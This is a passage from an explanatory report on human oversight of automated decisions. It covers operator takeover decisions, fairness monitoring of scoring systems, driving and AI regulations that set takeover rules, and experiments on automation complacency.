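| 2 | Neutral | 84 | 1,570 | 4,430 |
| 2 | Set by the rule | 73 | 810 | 4,930 |
| 0.5 | Neutral | 60 | 3,970 | −2,560 |
| 0.5 | Set by the rule | 9 | 335 | 160 |

The operator with good sensitivity does somewhat better by letting a few more faults through. The operator with poor sensitivity does real damage with a neutral criterion, because the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of hits. Under the rule, this operator should almost always leave the machine alone, and they then catch nine faults in a hundred. They need better evidence to be a useful safeguard, because no instruction about when to step in would make them one.

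The rule assumes that a failed takeover does no extra harm, although a startled driver may swerve into another lane. It also assumes that someone can measure B and C on the same scale. This is often the main difficulty in moral supervision, because calling off the drone's warning trades one person's privacy against other people's safety. A needless takeover and a missed one may also harm different people. A needless review takes ten minutes of a lender's staff time, while an unfair refusal that nobody catches loses the applicant a home. A lender that counted only its own losses would have its loan officers step in too rarely.

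### Patterns that single cases do not show

The signal detection model assumes that each case contains some evidence of whether it is faulty. Group-level unfairness may leave no such evidence. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. The unfairness is in the difference between the two approval rates, but a refused applicant from the second group may look just like one from the first, and each refusal may have a plausible reason.

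A standard formula gives the number of cases per group that an analyst needs to tell the two rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. The middle bracket measures how much the outcomes vary by chance. An operator who reads 20 files a day, split evenly between the groups, would need about 39 working days to see enough files, and would have to keep a tally because nobody could track the two rates from memory. If the gap were five percentage points instead of ten, the analyst would need about 1,560 cases per group.

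The lender refuses about 231 of the 385 applicants in the second group. At the first group's rate it would have refused about 39 fewer, but the figures do not show which 39, so an operator has no particular decision to take over. The remedy is to suspend or change the system, or to reassess all 231. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* similarly concludes that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed to detect biases at scale than physicians, who treat patients under time pressure.

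Organisations often use a rule of thumb instead of a significance test. *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) describes the four-fifths rule in US employment law, which presumes adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. A rate of 40% is exactly four-fifths of 50%, so the lender would not face the presumption even after 770 cases had established the gap. With small numbers, the rule can make the opposite error and flag a gap that depends on a single decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) retells an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which ten women and ten men apply for a job and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the rule, but one more invitation to a woman would have closed the gap.

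### A monitor that compares similar applicants

Case-level unfairness is easier to detect, because comparing the case with a similar one may reveal it. But there may be no similar applicant whom the system treated better, so Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed a fairness monitor that generates similar hypothetical cases for comparison.

The idea behind the fairness monitor comes from work on cheating in diesel emissions tests. Some cars ran cleanly on the official test cycle but polluted on the road. One way to catch them is to drive a route that differs only slightly from the official one and see whether emissions jump. The fairness monitor similarly changes an applicant's details a little and checks whether the score jumps.

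Let P be the scoring system, i a real applicant and i′ any other possible applicant. The system treats i fairly if, for every i′,

d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′))

Here d_in measures how different the two applicants are, and d_out measures how different their scores are. The function f sets how far the scores may differ for a given difference between the applicants, so applicants who are nearly alike must get nearly the same score.

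For each pair, the monitor calculates a fairness score by subtracting the actual gap in scores from the permitted gap. A negative fairness score means that the system has broken the condition. The monitor cannot try every possible applicant, so it searches from the real one. It generates a changed version, runs it through the scoring system and compares the resulting fairness score with the lowest so far. It usually moves towards lower fairness scores, but sometimes accepting a higher one helps it avoid getting stuck. When time runs out, the operator receives the applicant's result, the lowest fairness score and the invented applicant who produced it.

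Biewer and colleagues work through an example in which a toy hiring system combines five marks between 0 and 1 into an overall score. One applicant has 0.5 on four of the marks and 0.2 for special skills, and scores 0.67. An invented applicant with the same marks, except 0.13 for special skills, scores 0.49. The distance between the applicants is about 0.031, and at that distance the chosen f allows their scores to differ by about 0.126. They differ by 0.18, so the fairness score is about −0.054 and the monitor flags the case.

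Dwork and colleagues had earlier defined fairness using a fixed multiple of the distance instead of f. Biewer and colleagues found this too crude. In another version of the toy system, a harmless small step in the skills mark moves the score by 0.03. A multiple large enough to allow that step, about 6.7, would also allow a gap of 0.21 between the two applicants above, so it would miss the unfairness. Their f is looser over very short distances and stricter over longer ones.

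#### The university admissions example

Their main example is an imaginary university whose system scores applicants to its computer science PhD programme using the rank of their last university, their grade average and a test result. An employee called Unica rejects everyone below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. Checking all 4,096 applicants by hand for unfairness would be slow and error-prone. The monitor gives three of them a negative fairness score.

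Alexa has a low score and is due for rejection. Her invented twin, who differs only in having attended the university just below hers in the official ranking, has a much higher score. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, while most at the other are not. She concludes that Alexa's score is unfair and may reflect racial discrimination.

John has an average score, and his twin's is much lower. Unica reads John's file, finds a grade average of 1.8 and a test result of 13%, and rejects him because the system had scored him too high. Eugene has a top score, and his twin has only an average one. Unica suspects Eugene's score is too high, but he would have passed the threshold anyway, so she changes nothing.

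The monitor detects the inconsistency, and Unica has to work out which of the two scores is wrong and whether it matters. Biewer and colleagues think a person is necessary because there may be a good reason for treating two similar applicants differently, and nobody can fully formalise what counts as one. The invented twin may also be implausible, in which case Unica can dismiss the flag. Biewer and colleagues accept some false alarms of this kind in exchange for fewer misses.

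#### Who chooses the distances

What the monitor flags depends on d_in, d_out and f. If d_in assigned a large distance to a one-place difference in university rank, the monitor would permit a large gap in outputs and would not flag Alexa's case. Choosing d_in, d_out and f therefore means taking a position on which differences between people should count.

Biewer and colleagues argue that developers must find morally acceptable settings, as must those who can enforce them, such as public authorities, supervisory bodies and certifiers. They offer no default because the right settings depend on the context, and they call finding suitable settings an open research problem. Unica should probably not choose the settings alone, because an operator who could adjust the distances could also use them to remove inconvenient flags.

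A negative score proves that the system broke the condition, but a positive one proves little, since the search may have run out of time before finding a twin that reveals a violation. Because of automation bias, an operator may mistake "no violation found" for "fair". The monitor also misses unfairness that comes from outside the system, such as grades that were biased before the university received them. It does not directly detect group-level unfairness either, though Biewer and colleagues suggest keeping its results and checking whether it flags some groups more often. They had not yet tested the monitor with real decision-makers, so the admissions example explains how it should work but is not evidence that it helps.

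### Scoring operators when people disagree about fairness

To count hits and false alarms, someone has to determine which decisions were faulty. Laux and Ruschemeier object that for many oversight decisions the "unbiased true outcome" is difficult or impossible to identify. In their example of the ten women and ten men, the provider of the hiring system has adopted the four-fifths rule, which makes the result unfair, but the employer may judge the process fair. The provider's standard does not bind the employer's operator, who is supposed to protect the candidates' rights under EU non-discrimination law. That law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. If the operator flags the result, the flag counts as a hit under the four-fifths rule but as a false alarm under a standard that treats the process as fair.

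In legal proceedings, they add, no standard exists outside the procedure, so the only way to assess the outcome of a trial is through another legal procedure, such as an appeal. More data would not settle which standard to apply. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) make a related point about fairness in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so they ask whether a monitoring tool that detects only one kind of violation has succeeded.

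One reply is to choose a standard first and score people against it, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that a standard has to be chosen. Jakob and colleagues built an experiment on this approach. Participants learn a company's rule for awarding pay rises, which depends on three performance scores. They then review a panel's decisions, each shown with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flag those that might be biased. Decisions that break the rule count as signal and the rest as noise. Every response therefore has a correct answer, which let the researchers establish, for instance, that the harm a decision does mainly affects people's response bias and only slightly affects their sensitivity.

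This approach measures how well people detect departures from the rule, but the rule itself may be unfair. Suppose a company's rule rewards unbroken service, which penalises anyone who has taken parental leave. An operator who enforced it perfectly would have excellent sensitivity by this measure, yet would approve every unfair decision the rule produced.

Another reply is to measure consistency. The fairness monitor checks whether very similar people get similar scores, which doesn't require deciding what score Alexa deserved. People agree on this standard more easily, but they still disagree about who counts as very similar.

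An organisation could also use the outcomes of appeals, counting a flag as a hit if an independent reviewer later upholds it. This method builds on Laux and Ruschemeier's point about trials. It works only if the reviewed cases are a fair sample. People who do not know that the system treated them badly do not appeal, so the organisation would also need to send the reviewer some randomly chosen cases.

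The objection seems to rule out any single figure for an operator's sensitivity to unfairness. It still allows narrower claims, such as that an operator catches 70% of departures from a stated rule. It also has little force where unfairness begins with a plain mistake, as with the applicant who was denied credit because of a mistyped age. For contested cases, an organisation could ask several reviewers with different views and score operators only where the reviewers agree. But that would leave out cases like the woman in the doorway, where moral supervision is most needed.

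### What an operator can do by stopping the system

The chance q of a better decision depends partly on what the system lets the operator do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify systems by what the operator can do, using ideas from computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can calculate. They start from the oracle machine, an algorithm that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version the operator is the outside source, and they don't assume that the operator is right or even consistent.

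Some of the machine's questions to the operator have no effect on the outcome, whatever the answer. Chiodo and colleagues therefore count only "real queries", where different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The operator may also answer any question with an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but this option alone does not make a query real.

In "trivial monitoring" there are no real queries. The machine's output is the same whoever the operator is, and the operator can only let it through or stop it. In "endpoint action" there is a single real query at the end, and the operator's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction" there are several real queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and the machine continues working after each answer.

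Their example is a route planner. If it offers a single route that the driver can take or ignore, the driver is only monitoring. If it offers the fastest route, the most economical one and one that passes petrol stations, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver says they want to visit their sister. The planner then asks when, who else is coming and what they need to bring, and may suggest the train.

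This distinction differs from the one between a gate and a switch, which is about what happens if the operator does nothing. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, but Chiodo and colleagues would class it as trivial monitoring if the operator can only approve or block the output.

An operator who can only stop the system can take over successfully only when having no output is better than having the wrong one. In general, stopping the system can prevent a wrongful action, but it cannot provide something the system has wrongly withheld. If the drone is about to warn someone it should leave alone, stopping it gives the right result. But if a lender's system wrongly refuses a loan, stopping it leaves the applicant with no loan and no decision. Similarly, if Unica could only halt the process, she could save Alexa from rejection, but somebody else would have to give Alexa a proper score.

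An advantage of stopping is that the operator only has to recognise that something is wrong, whereas correcting an output requires being able to do the task about as well as the machine. Chiodo and colleagues call stopping a crucial safety role, but they expect its passivity to make automation bias and fatigue more likely, and they note that an operator may lack the courage or the perceived authority to halt a process. They also warn that having someone monitor the process can hide the fact that this person has too little power to intervene.

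They recommend more than trivial monitoring where possible, and favour involved interaction, because each question shows the operator something about what the machine is doing and gives them a chance to correct it. For example, a credit system could ask a loan officer whether a gap in employment should count against this applicant before it calculates the score. However, responsibility becomes harder to assign. After forty questions and answers, nobody may be able to say which one led to a bad decision, whereas a single choice at the end is easy to trace. More questions also mean more work, and a tired operator may answer them without thinking.

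The classification describes how much influence an operator could have, which may be far more than they use. It also doesn't account for how manageable the choices are for people. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but only the questions are practical for a person.

Chiodo and colleagues' model fits physical control less well. They class the safety driver of the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as a trivial monitor, because the driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise change the system's decisions. Yet a driver who takes the wheel can do much more than halt a calculation, such as steer around a pedestrian. The model covers only what happens until the machine stops, but the hardest part of a takeover for a driver comes after that. A loan officer who can only stop the system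 is limited in the way the model describes, unless the lender also gives them the authority to decide the application themselves.

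## What existing rules say about takeover

Regulators who write rules about takeover must judge what an operator can do. When they give a driver ten seconds to take the wheel, they are estimating how long drivers need, but the rule is not evidence that the estimate is right. These estimates are most explicit in driving rules, which set limits in seconds, so the rules on loans, jobs and benefits can be compared against them.

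### A car that drives until it asks for help

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods. The original version took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While it is on, it drives and must handle every situation, including its own failures. The driver may watch something on the car's display if national traffic law allows it.

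The car must keep checking that the driver is able to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The car must also have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

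The car also issues a request when it meets something it cannot handle. If it knows about the event in advance, as with a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. Engineers therefore have to time the request by working backwards from that stop. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds it must normally wait for the driver. It needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the hardest braking the regulation normally intends for such a stop. Unless the car slows down while it waits, the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit.

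For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem, and no minimum distance applies. It must keep driving in the meantime, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

The request to take over starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car stops whatever the driver was watching on its display. Within four seconds, the signal must become stronger and include vibration. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins its fallback, a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. The system then turns itself off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next engine start. After a severe failure, the car may begin the fallback at once, so the driver may have less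 than ten seconds to take over.

Drivers can take over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough. After a request, they can also take over just by holding the wheel, if the car confirms that they are attentive. The car checks that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or that their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. A driver could pass these checks of posture and gaze while still working out why the car requested a takeover. Sterz and colleagues call that knowledge epistemic access.

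The regulation also allows the car to weaken or ignore a driver's input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, and to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. The drafters evidently thought that a startled driver's first action could be worse than the car's. The simple takeover rule in the previous section does not account for this risk.

### A driver who supervises throughout

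*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed but only assist the driver. The driver must watch the road and the system the whole time and stays responsible for the car, so responsibility never passes to the system.

The car monitors whether the driver is still supervising. Above 10 km/h, it must warn the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road, and looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. The warning must get stronger within another three seconds. Within five seconds after that, the car must tell the driver to take control immediately. If the driver remains disengaged, the car must begin a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the first strengthened warning. The car must also warn a driver whose hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, though it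 may wait up to five seconds longer if the driver's eyes are on the road.

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's role | Available to take over | Supervises the whole time |
| First warning | After up to 30 seconds without two signs of availability | After 5 seconds of looking away |
| Takeover request or order to take control | Up to 15 seconds later | Up to 8 seconds later |
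| Start of the automatic stop | At least 10 seconds after the request | At most 10 seconds after the first strengthened warning |
| Time from last sign of attention to the start of the stop | 55 seconds or more, if the maker uses the full allowances | At most 18 seconds |

The ten-second limit in Regulation 157 is a minimum, which gives the driver time to put down a phone and look around, whereas the limit in Regulation 171 is a maximum, which restricts how long the car may keep driving without a supervisor. A driver who fell asleep at 130 km/h under Regulation 157 could travel about two kilometres before the car began to stop, which is acceptable only if the system can drive safely for that distance.

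Regulation 171 is much less specific about how much time a driver gets when the system reaches its limits. When the system detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a way the driver can control. Manufacturers must allow for the driver's reaction time, but the regulation sets no minimum. They must also list the limits that the system cannot detect and explain why the system is still safe despite them. In those cases, the driver has to notice the problem without a warning.

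UNECE's introduction warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less. It also concedes that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects to later rules that allow more capable assistance. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, its automation specialist Frank Mütze criticises asking a driver to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second, while remaining fully responsible in law. The experiments in the next section test whether drivers can do this, and whether ten seconds is enough for drivers who were not watching to take over.

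### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for systems that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road.

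The rules came as two instruments with different legal effects. One is a draft UN Regulation, number 185, under a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It was therefore not in force in early December 2026 and can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

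The other instrument, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the procedure in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). After a vote establishes the global regulation, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, or to give written notice if it cannot. The June vote therefore did not by itself bind American manufacturers.

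The new rules distinguish driving features that need a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over, from features that do not. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering body SAE, clarifies that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating conditions. A fallback user can take over instead, but the car must still be able to cope if that person does not respond. If the system cannot continue in a car without a steering wheel, the only option is to stop safely, unless someone can help remotely.

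The drafts' time limits are less explicit than those in Regulation 157. According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, monitoring and the safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that its vehicle is safe. This approach can suit both a robotaxi and a lorry better than a single number could, but it leaves more of the judgement about what a fallback user can do to the manufacturer and the approving authority.

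The existing rules do not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the ETSC proposed in autumn 2026. A car might tell the user to get ready and then, a minute later, ask them to drive. If the first message starts the handover, the user seems to have had a minute to take over, even if they had only seconds after the actual request. The sponsors do not want an advance notice to count as the start of the handover.

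The sponsors also want the car to go straight to its safe stop if there is too little time for a handover, and to abandon a handover if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the time runs out. At present, being suitably engaged seems to depend partly on touching the steering wheel. The sponsors would instead require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Other proposals would require the car to give an unresponsive user stronger warnings and to cut off any entertainment it allowed only because it was driving. Regulation 157 already requires both. The sponsors describe several of their proposals as clarifications, so manufacturers may already have to do some of these things.

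One proposal covers a passenger who asks to drive a car that does not need a fallback user. The sponsors worry that manufacturers could read the text as requiring the car to begin handing over whenever someone asks. They would allow the car to begin handing over only if it determines that the person is available to drive. A working group was due to begin the next phase of work in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft amendments due by January 2029. The group may also have to decide what a vehicle should do when expected help from a remote person does not come.

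### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) contains the best-known oversight rule for decisions about people. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These rights include protection from discrimination, so the article covers much of moral supervision as well as task supervision.

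As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. To the same extent, it must enable them to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

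These provisions give an overseer abilities and powers but do not specify when to use them. A loan officer could understand the scoring system, know about automation bias and have a working override button but never press it, and the provider would not have broken Article 14. The provision on automation bias is also based on the assumption that awareness helps. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, which gives little reason for confidence in that assumption.

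Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by matching faces against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule creates a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no action follows unless they verify the match. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. The check would also not protect the woman in the doorway if the drone profiled her for staying there too long, because that involves no identification.

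A separate provision, Article 26, requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A lender that found a large unexplained gap between two groups' approval rates might have to do this. But this duty concerns the system as a whole, and the lender could fulfil it without reconsidering any application it had already refused.

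None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

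The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people affected by an automated decision ask for a human to take over in some cases. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

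Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender might argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer makes the decision, even if the officer signs whatever the score suggests. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The EDPS gives similar advice on design, though not as legal interpretation. It says an organisation should treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

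Under Article 12 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell a person what action it has taken on their request within one month, which it can extend by two further months for complex or numerous requests. But Article 22 does not require the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime. If an automated system refuses someone a flat, even a careful human review may come after somebody else has moved in.

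This arrangement partly solves the problem that a machine cannot detect unfairness, because a person who knows their own circumstances may notice what the machine missed. But Alexa, the applicant in the university admissions example, would know only her own marks and not her invented twin's score, so she might never ask for a review.

### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, describes how organisations could make human intervention more than a formality. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says that it is not a test of legal compliance.

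Several items address operators' lack of time or power. Institutions should set a maximum workload for each shift, give operators no other tasks while they oversee a system, and provide cool-down periods after demanding decisions. Operators should have "stop-the-line" authority, borrowed from factory practice, to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. The hiring manager in Gaube and colleagues' example lacked this authority.

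The checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as withdrawing funds. It also recommends that the institution have a documented way to break a tie between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. These recommendations are not binding, but they cover considerably more decisions than the AI Act, which requires a second person only for remote biometric identification.

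The EDPS also suggests measuring performance, for example by the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. Override frequency is a poor measure on its own, because a change in response bias alone can raise it. A more informative suggestion is that the institution regularly plant anomalies, when it can do so without affecting anyone, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. If the tests also included sound decisions, they could separate sensitivity from response bias. The EDPS also suggests that auditors sample the logs, perhaps 10% of them, and include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

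The checklist does not specify what should cause an operator to step in, how long the operator has, or what happens to the person affected while the operator decides. It asks for "realistic timeframes" and a measurement of operators' average reaction time, but leaves the institution to decide what is realistic. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the checklist says the institution should not put it into production before dealing with the risks.

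### Military decisions

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" with a number or require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. Being unable to do so is something like a trigger, and the required fallback is to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

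### Whether any rule sets the terms of a moral takeover

Regulation 157 sets a trigger, a time budget and a fallback for taking over control of a car. None of the rules on decisions about people described here sets all three for moral takeover, though some set one or two.

| | Regulation 157 | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event, a failure or an unavailable driver | None | A request from the person affected | None |
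| Time limit | Normally at least 10 seconds before the fallback | None | One month to report the action taken, with a possible extension to three | None, only "realistic timeframes" |
| Check that the operator is ready | Signs of availability in the last 30 seconds | None while the system runs | None | Training and planted anomalies |
| If nobody acts | The car stops | Not specified, except that nobody may act on an unconfirmed biometric match | Not specified | Not specified |

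Some of the difference is justified. A car can detect that lane markings have disappeared, but a benefits system can't detect that a decision is unjust. Stopping is also a reasonable fallback on most roads, whereas the "safe state" in Article 14 has no obvious meaning for a claimant waiting for money. A fixed trigger would also be crude. If every conflict between two income records sent a claim to a caseworker, caseworkers might spend much of their time on typing errors.

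These reasons do not explain why the rules set no time limit for an operator's review and no default outcome, since neither requires a machine that understands fairness. For example, a legislature could decide that any automated proposal to stop an existing claimant's benefits triggers a caseworker's review within ten working days, and that the agency must keep paying until the review is complete. The caseworker might still misjudge the claim, and the agency would sometimes pay people who were not entitled to the money. But a backlog would then cost the agency money instead of leaving the claimant without any, which would give the agency a reason to employ enough caseworkers.

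## Experiments on noticing malfunctions and taking back control

In a takeover, the operator notices that something is wrong, works out what is happening, makes a first deliberate input and then steadies the system. Researchers have studied these steps mainly with volunteers in simulated cockpits and cars. Nearly all of this work concerns task supervision.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Bainbridge described how attention declines during long, uneventful watches. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and researchers have since observed it in people who look for intrusions into computer networks, supervise semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

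Operators can become complacent even when they are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

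The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant groups were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those in the alternating group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

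*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the same design with 24 adults, gives more detail. The researchers programmed 16 malfunctions into every ten minutes, of which the routine caught 14 at the high level and nine at the low level. When it caught one, a red light came on. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer on one of four meters drifted off centre, and the participant had ten seconds to respond before the fault corrected itself. The researchers had told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should focus on the other two tasks.

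After 40 minutes, the group with alternating reliability was detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine missed an average of 4.5 out of 16 malfunctions, so person and routine together caught about 94%. The detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. It improved when the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, but never reached the alternating group's rate.

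Average reliability cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in the alternating group as in the two constant groups combined. The researchers suggest that people form an opinion of a machine early on and have no reason to revise it if the machine always behaves the same way. To their surprise, the constant groups performed about equally badly whether the routine caught 14 malfunctions or nine. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them.

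Participants who only monitored did well, which seems to conflict with research on vigilance. The likely reason is that something happened on their screens every minute or so, far more often than in most control rooms. An operator who watches for both malfunctions and unfairness has at least two tasks, so the results for participants who also had other tasks may better predict that operator's performance. However, the competing tasks in the experiment were manual, and nobody has shown that looking for moral problems diverts attention in the same way.

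### How much the machine does

Noticing and recovering from a failure may also depend on the degree of automation, or how much of the work the machine does. The surveillance drone could merely highlight people in the video or, with more automation, classify their behaviour, recommend a warning or issue the warning itself.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a trade-off that they named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but worsens performance when it fails. They base this on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which used rank correlations (from −1 to +1). Degree of automation had a correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by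 hand. People with more automation also tended to know less about the state of the system.

The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure apparently comes from only two of the six experiments, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The meta-analysis also used the rank order of significant results, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in seconds or errors.

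*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from a simulated flight experiment. A computer either handled the whole attack, or found and identified the target and left weapon release to the pilot. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision. For the drone, this suggests letting the operator decide on each warning, even if the machine finds and classifies the people.

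Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so the trade-off may not apply to experts doing realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures with a computer system that did varying amounts of the work. Their awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure. They had argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict behaviour in the other.

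Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. The most serious is that a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working, but the trade-off concerns what happens when the aid itself fails. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were, which a well-trained operator could answer without knowing the current readings. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. Finally, the operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation.

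*A Response to Wickens et al. (2019)* (2020) answers each objection and keeps the sceptical conclusion. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers had defined failure too narrowly or too broadly to test such predictions well. Several air accidents began when an aid received false data from a faulty sensor and did what its designers intended, though a pilot would hardly regard it as working properly. The evidence for the trade-off is fairly good for novices with simple simulations but, as Wickens and colleagues accept, remains unsettled for experts.

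### Regaining an understanding of the situation

An operator who notices a problem or receives an alert still has to find out what is going on. Psychologists call this knowledge "situation awareness". For a driver, it includes knowing where the other cars are, how fast they are approaching and what they will probably do next.

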